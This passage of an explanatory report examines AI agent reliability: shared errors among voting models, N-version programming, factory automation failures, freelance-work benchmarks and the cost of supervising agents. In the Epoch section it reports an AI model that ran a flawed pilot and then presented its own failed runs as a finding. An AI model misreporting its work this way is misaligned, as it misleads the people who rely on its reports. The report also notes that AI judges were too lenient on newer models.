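| Share of errors with a common cause | If each agent is wrong 10% of the time | If each agent is wrong 1% of the time |
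|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Half | 5.7% | 0.51% |

Shared errors matter more as agents improve. If agents share a fraction c of their errors, voting can't cut the error rate by more than a factor of 1/c, however many agents vote. Adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting errors tenfold, therefore requires agents that share less than a tenth of their errors. If they share half, five agents would bring a 10% error rate down to 5.1%, and adding more voters could not bring it below 5%.

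Even physical safety equipment falls short of that standard. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It recommended assuming that 11% to 20% of failures have a common cause, depending on the equipment, up from 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. If 12% of the oil pump's failures also disabled its standby, the plant would lose about seven hours a year instead of 20 minutes.

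Voting can still save money. The refund agent in the earlier example gets 50 refunds wrong in every 1,000. If half its errors are shared, a vote among three agents leaves about 27 wrong. At ten minutes per correction, that saves nearly four hours of a clerk's work but requires 2,000 extra runs. Voting therefore saves money if each extra run costs less than the clerk's wages for about seven seconds.

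The shop could also run two agents and send only their disagreements to a clerk. On the same assumptions, the clerk would check about 48 of every 1,000 refunds, and about 26 wrong ones would get through. This matches the three-way vote with half the extra computing. Neither arrangement comes close to the 99% reliability a refund desk needs before people can stop checking the rest.

### Programs that failed together

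Software engineers have tried this kind of voting since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap.

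Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to do the same job fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million more.

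Of the 27 programs, 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't blame the specification for the shared faults.

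Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper acknowledged that the result might not hold for other programs and that voting might still be useful. But supporters would also find it hard to prove that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish this at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

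Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. More than half of those 48 got all million cases right, but two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents had made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

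Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Most of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so removing it would have achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction that voting did. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same cases.

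### How often models make the same mistake

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. They had 12 models, several small or old, write programs for 224 problems, discarded programs that failed basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. Voting among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, only 43% of the gain expected if the programs' errors had been independent. That 43% fell to 27% when the same model wrote all three programs. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

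If those fractions applied to an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, voting would lower its error rate to about 7% with mixed models and 8% with copies of one model, both higher than the 5.7% in the half-shared example. Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out very easy and very hard problems, so the fractions could differ for office tasks.

Models also share errors outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. More accurate agents may therefore gain less from checking one another.

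*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a law firm that didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which model to believe.

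Even a large and varied group of models can all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Calculations based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. A company that tests its agents in pairs could therefore overestimate the reliability of a larger group. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was about as useful as 2.2 independent ones.

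Some of this agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong, and found that in some cases the test was at fault. Faulty questions can't explain the programming results, however, because researchers traced many of those shared failures to particular mistakes in the code.

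### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked on at least one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake, which took 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The agents all used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

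MAKER treats every move as a separate task:

1. It gives a new agent the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because such responses are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking new agents the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It gives the winning position to the next agent.

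Let p be the chance that one agent gets a move right. In the worst case, all the agents that are wrong agree with one another. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is then

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each agent is right 99.9% of the time, one working alone would almost certainly make an error within the first few thousand moves. Requiring a lead of two votes for each move gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, so a million perfect moves cost only a little over three times as much as a million unchecked ones.

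The method needs small steps because votes count only if answers match. An agent that made 100 moves at a time, with 99% accuracy on each, would usually get at least one wrong, and its wrong sequences could differ in many ways. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, 100-move steps would cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves at that accuracy, and 1,000-move steps about 23,000 times as much.

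Voting also needs errors that vary from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times, though one move in the full puzzle still took 18 rounds of voting. Voting makes matters worse if agents give one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If an agent is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead would reduce its success rate to 23%.

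Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well because every move has one right answer and the researchers supplied the strategy. As they acknowledge, a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. An office could similarly split up work such as copying thousands of invoice lines into a ledger. But nobody can write out in advance the steps for deciding whether an angry customer deserves an exception, and agents that all misread the returns policy in the same way would agree on the wrong answer. If many failures in real work come from unclear requests or missing information, as OpenAI's internal results suggest, voting would not fix them.

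Meyerson and colleagues hope to have agents plan the steps as well and report promising early results with multiplication. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether most valuable work can be divided this finely.

### Second opinions, tests and proofs

Agents can review one another's answers instead of voting on them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that this often works better when the reviewer comes from a different model family, because models tend to favour answers that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those from other families. This supports the view that agents will take over much of the checking, provided employers pay for models from more than one company.

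A different model can still share the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. For this reason, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model. Suppose an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and an employer expects a reviewer to miss 5% of those errors. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 0.25% of refunds will stay wrong. If the reviewer shares half of the agent's mistakes and misses 5% of the rest, about 2.6% will stay wrong.

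Agents that argue until they agree can still settle on a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses when agents can correct one another, but leaves general debate out of its main model because the messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

An automated test compares the agent's result with an expected answer, so the source of that answer matters more than who runs the test. In *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?*, Zinner (2026) imagines a company whose agents connect online shops to accounting software. The agents follow a published example that puts amounts in the wrong accounts. They also base their tests on that example, so the tests pass and the error spreads to several customers' books. Tests based on ordinary accounting rules might have caught it.

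A formal proof can rule out more errors than a test because it shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Simple software can check each step of the proof, so an agent can make any number of attempts and the checker will reject the invalid ones. But the proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification, which may itself be wrong. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which researchers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically, which exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. Few offices have rules precise enough to specify formally. A policy that allows refunds "where reasonable", for example, can't be used in a proof until somebody defines "reasonable".

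### Which office work has a cheap check

An easy independent check uses information the agent didn't produce and takes much less work than redoing the task. Some office work already has such a check.

| Work | Cheap independent check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and payments | Compare with the order, the payment and the goods returned | Whether the customer deserved an exception |
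| Bookkeeping | Compare with bank statements | The right amount in the wrong account |
| Copying data from forms | Compare totals and look for impossible values | A wrong but plausible name or date |
| Programming | Run automated tests, and prove small critical parts correct | A program that does something the customer didn't want |
| References in reports | Look up each source and quotation | A real source that doesn't support the argument |
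| Market analysis, strategy and negotiation | Usually none | Most errors of judgement |

Checking the warehouse's records would have exposed the refund agent's double payment, and looking up the references in Deloitte Australia's report would have shown that some of the works cited did not exist.

The argument that errors will soon stop mattering is strongest for tasks where a check can identify which attempt worked. A market report has no such check, so a manager who receives four attempts still has to choose among them.

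Employers can also create checks by changing how they work. A shop could have its agent choose the reason for each refund from a fixed list, so that software can compare the amount with the policy. Somebody has to write that list and the rules behind it, and the check makes up for that effort soonest where the same kinds of case recur.

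## Why automation failed where products vary, and whether office work is similar

Robots pay off best in factories that make huge numbers of the same thing, because each new product requires programming, equipment and fault-finding before the robot saves any work. But variety was only part of the reason for the best-known failures of factory automation. In the 1980s, Japanese firms made dozens of different parts on machines that American firms used for about ten. An AI agent needs much less preparation for a new task than a robot does, and in November 2026 the best agent completed 41% of a varied set of freelance projects. However, every project came with a written brief, and much office work depends on things nobody has written down.

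### The cost of a small batch

Before a robot cell can load a new part into a milling machine, somebody has to program the robot's movements, make a fixture to hold the part and a gripper that fits it, and sort out the faults that appear in the first run. Suppose this takes 30 hours for each new part, while a worker can load parts by hand in three minutes each. Suppose too that the robot needs no attention once it works. (All these figures are invented.) The preparation time per part is then

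preparation per part = preparation time ÷ number of parts made

| | 100,000 identical parts | 100 batches of 50 different parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts made | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Total preparation | 30 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Preparation per part | About 1 second | 36 minutes |
| Total time to load by hand | 5,000 hours | 250 hours |

The robot saves more than 99% of the labour when parts are identical, but takes 12 times as much labour as loading by hand when batches are small. The factory breaks even at 600 parts of one kind.

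Faults also matter more in small batches. If the cell ruins ten parts before it runs properly, the factory loses 0.01% of a batch of 100,000 but 20% of a batch of 50.

Repeat orders help because the factory can keep the program and the fixture, but somebody still has to swap the equipment and check the first part. If that takes an hour, each repeat batch of 50 saves an hour and a half, and the factory recovers the original 30 hours after 20 batches. Few small manufacturers can count on a customer ordering the same part 20 times.

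### General Motors, Tesla and Adidas

General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s. Its showpiece Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots to help weld, paint and assemble luxury cars for three of its brands. The press reported that robots sprayed paint on one another, smashed into cars and fitted the wrong parts, and that driverless carts stood still while technicians looked for software faults. GM sent some cars to an older Cadillac plant for repainting, and later gave some of the robots' work back to people.

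Haste probably did more damage at GM than product variety, because the company had installed several new technologies at once and was trying to get them working while it built cars for sale. Variety does make it easier to fit the wrong part, since a plant that makes one model has fewer parts to confuse. But the robots that painted each other would have done so even if the plant had made only one model.

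GM could compare Hamtramck with a plant in Fremont, California, which it reopened with Toyota in 1984. The venture rehired many of the plant's former workers, adopted Toyota's methods and used much less new technology than Hamtramck. John Krafcik, then a researcher at MIT, found that Fremont needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts and 16 at one of Toyota's own plants in Japan. These figures suggest that GM could have gained a great deal without robots, but they don't measure the harm robots did, because the Massachusetts plant wasn't highly automated either.

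Tesla later took over the Fremont plant and began making its Model 3 there in July 2017. It planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but made only 2,425 in the whole of the last quarter. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2018 that a complex network of conveyor belts hadn't worked and that the company had removed it. At Tesla's battery factory, a robot meant to place fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing to pick up the mats. Tesla tested the mats, found they made no difference, and stopped using them. In June 2018 it set up another assembly line, with more manual work, in a large tent beside the Fremont plant, and made just over 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of that month.

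Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". The case is poor evidence about product variety, because Tesla planned to make the car in huge numbers and at first sold it with only one battery and one drivetrain. The company had tried to automate too much too quickly. But the mats show that a robot can struggle even with a single product if the material is soft and lies slightly differently each time.

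Adidas is the closest example of automation failing because products varied. Between 2016 and 2018 it opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, to make shoes close to its customers and change designs quickly. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at two suppliers in Asia. Reuters reported that the factories were expensive and that the technology was hard to extend to other products. The equipment suited running shoes with knitted uppers, but a leather shoe with a rubber sole needs a different way of joining the parts.

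The factories' small scale was also a problem for Adidas. Each was supposed to make about 500,000 pairs a year, while the company sold around 400 million. Even at full output, the two would have made one pair in 400, so a lot of engineering was spread over very few shoes. Most of Adidas's suppliers were already in Asia. The company didn't publish enough about its costs for outsiders to separate the effects of variety, scale and location.

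### The same machines in America and Japan

In the 1980s, many manufacturers hoped that flexible manufacturing systems would make small batches cheap. These systems typically link several computer-controlled machine tools with automatic transport, so they can switch between parts without a long set-up. Definitions varied, and UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, described flexible manufacturing as an approach to a set of manufacturing problems rather than a single technology. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* surveyed 253 sites, found exponential growth in Japan, the United States and Western Europe, and inferred that "factory-of-the-future concepts" would soon be widespread.

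*Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School, examined how well firms used flexible systems, which a count of installations doesn't show. It compared 35 systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. They were similar in size, averaging seven machines in America and six in Japan, but the two countries got very different results.

| Average per system | United States | Japan |
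|---|---|---|
| Types of part made | 10 | 93 |
| New types of part added in a year | 1 | 22 |
| Yearly output of each type | 1,727 | 258 |
| Parts made in a day | 88 | 120 |
| Utilisation over two shifts | 52% | 84% |
| Labour to develop the system | 25,000 hours | 6,000 hours |

The Japanese systems made about nine times as many types of part as the American ones and still produced more parts in total. Eighteen of the Japanese systems and none of the American ones could run unattended for a time. *Japan's Role in a Post-Fordist Age* (1989) describes robots at a Fanuc factory making parts for other robots at night in the dark.

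Jaikumar blamed American management, not the technology. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce in the Japanese companies he studied but only 8% in the American ones. In the Japanese companies, small teams of engineers developed each system, then stayed to run and improve it. American firms tended to treat a flexible system like a conventional production line, so once it could make its first few parts, they were reluctant to risk adding more.

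The study doesn't prove that management explains the whole difference. Japanese firms may have chosen parts that were more alike, which would have made switching easier. Their work was also repetitive by the standards of a small workshop. The invented cell breaks even after making 600 of a part, so a part made 258 times a year would break even in a little over two years, ignoring the time spent switching between parts.

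Later evidence from car plants suggests that product variety has a modest effect on productivity. MacDuffie, Sethuraman and Fisher, in *Product Variety and Manufacturing Performance* (1996), compared 70 assembly plants around the world. Greater complexity in the parts that workers had to handle reduced productivity, but plants run on Toyota's principles coped with variety better than traditional ones. Similarly, an employer with people who know how to set up AI agents and keep improving them might get much more from the same agents than its competitors do.

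### How varied office work is

Office records suggest a mixture of repetition and variety. A Dutch financial institution released a log of 13,087 loan and overdraft applications for *BPI Challenge 2012*, a contest in analysing business processes. The applications followed 4,366 different sequences of steps. The most common sequence, in which the lender turned the applicant down almost at once, accounted for about a quarter of them. The remaining sequences averaged just over two applications each.

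That figure overstates the variety a clerk would notice, because one extra phone call to a customer counts as a new sequence. But two applications can also go through identical steps and need quite different decisions.

Unusual cases can be hard even in work that looks routine. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an accounting office for *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) and described staff trying to settle an overdue invoice with some of the records missing. The official procedure relied on complete records, so the staff had to work out what had happened from the documents they could find. Her study covers a single office and is more than 40 years old, but offices still have to deal with missing paperwork.

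Exceptions also take longer to handle than routine cases. In the refund shop, a clerk needs six minutes per refund on average, which could mean four minutes for each of the 80% that are routine and 14 minutes for each of the rest. An agent that handled every routine refund perfectly would then process 80% of the cases but save only 53% of the clerk's time. Unless agents can also handle exceptions, a company can automate most of its cases and still need a large part of its staff.

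The mix of work can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related job postings covered a broader mix of work and AI-related projects had larger budgets. If cheaper AI leads clients to ask for more ambitious combinations of tasks, human work could become less repetitive.

### Instructions in place of tooling

A robot needs a new fixture for a new part, while an AI agent may need only a page of instructions. Suppose the refund shop starts receiving about 50 claims a year for damaged deliveries. A clerk who takes six minutes per claim would spend five hours a year on them. The agent would need two and a quarter hours of human time in the first year if a manager can explain the task in an hour and checking and correcting take a minute and a half per claim, as before. It would break even after 14 claims, compared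 with 600 parts for the robot.

The saving depends on how much the manager has to tell the agent. If the manager first has to spend ten hours learning how experienced staff handle damaged deliveries, the agent breaks even only after 147 claims, which would take nearly three years to arrive.

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a forum essay by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, argues that this kind of context is the biggest obstacle to automating software work. An experienced employee may know that three people have tried to change part of a program and that each attempt went badly. Nobody has written this down, and the employee may not think of it until somebody proposes a fourth attempt. Writing out everything such a person knows would take millions of words and still leave gaps. An agent could ask more questions, but answering them would take up its colleagues' time. So it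 guesses, usually correctly, but the wrong guesses can waste a lot of time.

The essay also explains how the problem could shrink. Future agents might read a company's entire history of messages, documents and past decisions, or learn on the job as people do. New companies could keep good written records from the start for agents to read. Each new task would then need almost no preparation, because the same background would serve every task. The essay is based on experience rather than measurements, so it can't establish how soon this will happen.

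Testing is harder to cut. The shop needs about 300 error-free test cases to be confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, and it would take six years to receive that many damaged-delivery claims. The shop could invent some claims, or assume that an agent that handles ordinary refunds well will handle these too, but either would be somewhat risky. For small categories of work, it may be simpler for someone to keep checking every result. Agents can therefore be worth using for varied work long before they can be trusted to do it unsupervised.

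### A test on 240 different projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, in effect built a test of high-mix work. They bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere, and filtered heavily to reach a final set of 240. These include product designs, floor plans, animations, data analysis and music. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200.

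The agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and must deliver finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time.

| Date | Best published result | Automation rate |
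|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means about 99 projects instead of six.

Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents tested in July had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it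 until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This set-up is a kind of tooling, but it served all 240 projects, whereas a factory robot would have needed new equipment for most of them.

Each project is in effect a batch of one, with no trial run, so the result is strong evidence that agents avoid much of the cost that kept robots out of small-batch production. In a related argument, Mazeika and colleagues say that calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, whereas an AI with general skills might learn those jobs too.

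Variety still matters in another way, because agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. In 2025 their few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for agents, so METR's time horizons would be a poor guide to which of these projects an agent could do.

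### What still goes wrong

The first agents often failed in basic ways. Mazeika and colleagues judged 46% of the work to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. They found corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Some work had more than one fault. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Many agents couldn't check their own work, especially if that meant looking at a three-dimensional model or playing a game.

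By July the failures were less obvious. Claude Fable 5, asked to redesign an engagement ring, produced a much better model than earlier agents had, but the prongs holding the stone were still crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

That bathroom shows why varied work is hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older models. On newer models, the judge was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It could rank models fairly well but could not determine whether a client should accept a given piece of work. An employer could write a special check for each kind of project,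 but that would again require preparation, which a small batch is unlikely to justify.

Human judges took 11.4 minutes on average to check a project, so checking all 240 once would take about 46 hours, compared with the more than 6,000 hours professionals had spent on the originals. If the 41% that Claude Fable 5.2 completed were of typical length, a client could save roughly 2,500 hours by trying the agent first and hiring people for the rest. That estimate is probably too high, because the judges could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have. The client would also have to pay for computing. The Center allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's fee.

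### From freelance projects to an office

Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most office tasks because a client who hires a stranger has to explain the job. Mazeika and colleagues also left out of their freelance test any projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* calls the test's briefs underspecified compared with those in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Brand and Burnham point out that both tests still give the agent all the information it needs and don't require it to know a company's policies or plans. They expect a high score to mean that people will delegate and check more of their work, as programmers do, rather than that whole jobs will disappear.

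The index could also understate how well agents would do in an ordinary office. It favours work that judges can see or hear, so it contains a lot of animation and design, which few accountants do. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was 4%, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, which are mostly research and writing. On APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, the best score was 30%, even though those tasks take experts about two hours and GDPval's take about seven. APEX-Agents surrounds each task with irrelevant files, as a real office might, but its makers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI, so the irrelevant files may not be the main reason scores are lower than on GDPval.

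*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on Epoch AI's regular office work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for changes if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Giving an agent context also doesn't ensure that it will pick out what matters. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still drew a cluttered chart where a staff designer made a clean one.

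The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, but its staff still plan the research and design the more complicated graphics.

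## What it costs people to supervise agents

An AI agent can save most of an hour's work or almost none of it, depending on how long people spend instructing it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Textile mills faced a similar supervision problem when weavers began tending several looms at once, and driverless taxi companies face it now. One remote worker can support dozens of taxis because each car signals when it needs help. Office agents often give no sign when they are wrong, so someone has to read their work, and people are bad at spotting rare mistakes.

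### When an agent saves time

Stakenborg's model has the agent try again after each failure. If a person puts the work right instead, the time saved on each task is

time saved = time by hand − instruction − review − (failure rate × repair time)

Suppose a person needs an hour to do a task and an hour to repair a failed attempt. An agent that needs 15 minutes of instruction and review and succeeds 90% of the time saves an average of 60 − 15 − 6 = 39 minutes. If instruction and review take 40 minutes and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, it saves 60 − 40 − 18 = 2 minutes. Making the second agent succeed every time would raise the saving to 20 minutes, while halving its instruction and review time would raise it to 22.

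So far the reviewer catches every failure. Silent errors add another cost:

time saved = time by hand − instruction − review − (rate of caught failures × repair time) − (rate of silent errors × cost of a silent error)

Suppose the reviewer misses one failure in five, and each missed failure adds ten hours of work later. The first agent now saves about 28 minutes per task. The second loses about 30 minutes per task, because the reviewer misses a mistake in 6% of its tasks.

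An employer can use the same figures to work out when to stop reviewing. Suppose review accounts for 10 of the first agent's 15 minutes. Each failure the reviewer catches saves nine hours, because an hour's repair replaces ten hours of trouble. Review is worth the time as long as the agent fails on more than about 2.3% of tasks. If a silent error caused 100 hours of trouble instead of ten, the employer would need to keep reviewing until the failure rate fell to about 0.2%. An agent therefore needs to be more reliable to work alone on some jobs than on others, even when the jobs take the same time to check.

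### How many machines one person can tend

*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) reports that an American weaver worked one handloom in 1802, but by 1902 tended seven or eight power looms and produced more than 25 times as much cloth an hour. The power looms ran by themselves until a thread broke or the shuttle ran out of yarn. If two stopped at once, one had to wait for the weaver. Textile engineers call this lost time "interference" (Trastelis, 1978, *Mathematical Man-Machine Analysis for a Weave Room with Collaborating Weavers*).

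People who supervise several agents have the same problem. Take an agent that runs for 60 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's time. The most agents that one person can keep going is

ceiling = (running time + attention time) ÷ attention time = 70 ÷ 10 = 7

That requires the agents to stop in turn, so that six are always running while the person helps the seventh. If they stop at random, some have to wait for help. The table assumes that running times and attention times both vary randomly, following exponential distributions with those averages.

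| Agents per person | Agents running, on average | Share of the person's time spent helping | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14% | None |
| 3 | 2.5 | 41% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 3.8 | 64% | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 4.9 | 81% | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 5.7 | 96% | 35 minutes |

An idle agent costs very little, whereas a mill had to pay for every idle loom. If the work isn't urgent, an office can therefore give each person more agents than would make sense for looms. But somebody who spends ten minutes on each stop can handle at most six an hour, however many agents are waiting.

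Faster agents don't raise that limit either. Bessen points out that a faster loom runs out of yarn sooner. Similarly, an agent that does the same work in 30 minutes needs help twice as often, which lowers the limit from seven agents to four. Each person's output rises only if agents do more work between stops or each stop takes less time. Longer time horizons could increase the work done between stops, if people are willing to leave agents alone for longer.

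Moving between machines also takes time. In Trastelis's figures, a shuttle loom stopped about 1.5 times an hour and needed about a minute of repair work per hour. Based on repair time alone, one weaver could tend about 58 looms. But in a 20,000-square-foot room, walking from one stopped loom to the next took about 25 seconds on average, which would lower the maximum to about 37. Trastelis reports that weavers in 1978 tended from 25 to 50 or more looms, most of them automated.

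People who switch between agents have to remember what each one was doing. In *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a programmer describes keeping five tasks going in parallel and reading pages of wordy analysis to find the few relevant lines. If it takes five minutes to get back into a task, each ten-minute stop becomes 15 minutes, and the number of agents one person can supervise falls from seven to five.

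Bessen says that new weavers might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, because they worked slowly, caused errors and noticed them late. He attributes much of the saving in labour to what weavers learned on the job. Most people who supervise agents have done so for no more than a year or two, so the effort it takes today may also overstate what experienced supervisors will need.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

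Driverless taxi companies publish some of the few real figures on how many machines a person can support. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. The Chinese operator Pony.ai has reported up to 20 cars per remote assistant, with a target of 30. In Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said the ratio had "improved significantly" but gave no new figure in his prepared remarks.

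The ratio of remote operators to self-driving vehicles depends on regulation as well as technology. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the requirement.

Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week at the time. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. This level of support hasn't stopped the service from growing. By June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put it at more than 500,000 rides a week.

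Counting only remote assistants makes the saving look too large, because driverless taxis also need people to clean and maintain them, answer customers and rescue stranded cars. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes a 2024 study that modelled the whole service and estimated that driverless taxis would need 57% to 76% fewer frontline workers than ordinary ones. One worker would therefore do the work of roughly two to four, a much smaller saving than the ratio of one remote assistant to 43 cars suggests. The estimate depends on the model's staffing assumptions, but an office would similarly overstate its saving if it counted only the people who approve an agent's work.

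For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies in 2026 how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high ratio of cars to operators means that the cars rarely need help or that each request takes only seconds.

The ratios are also a poor guide for agents that make errors without flagging them. Waymo's staff respond when a car requests help rather than watching continuously, and the car can reject their advice. If somebody had to review a recording of every ride to check the car's driving, one person could cover only a few cars. An office agent can approach Waymo's ratio only if it reliably detects when it needs help.

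Supervisors make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

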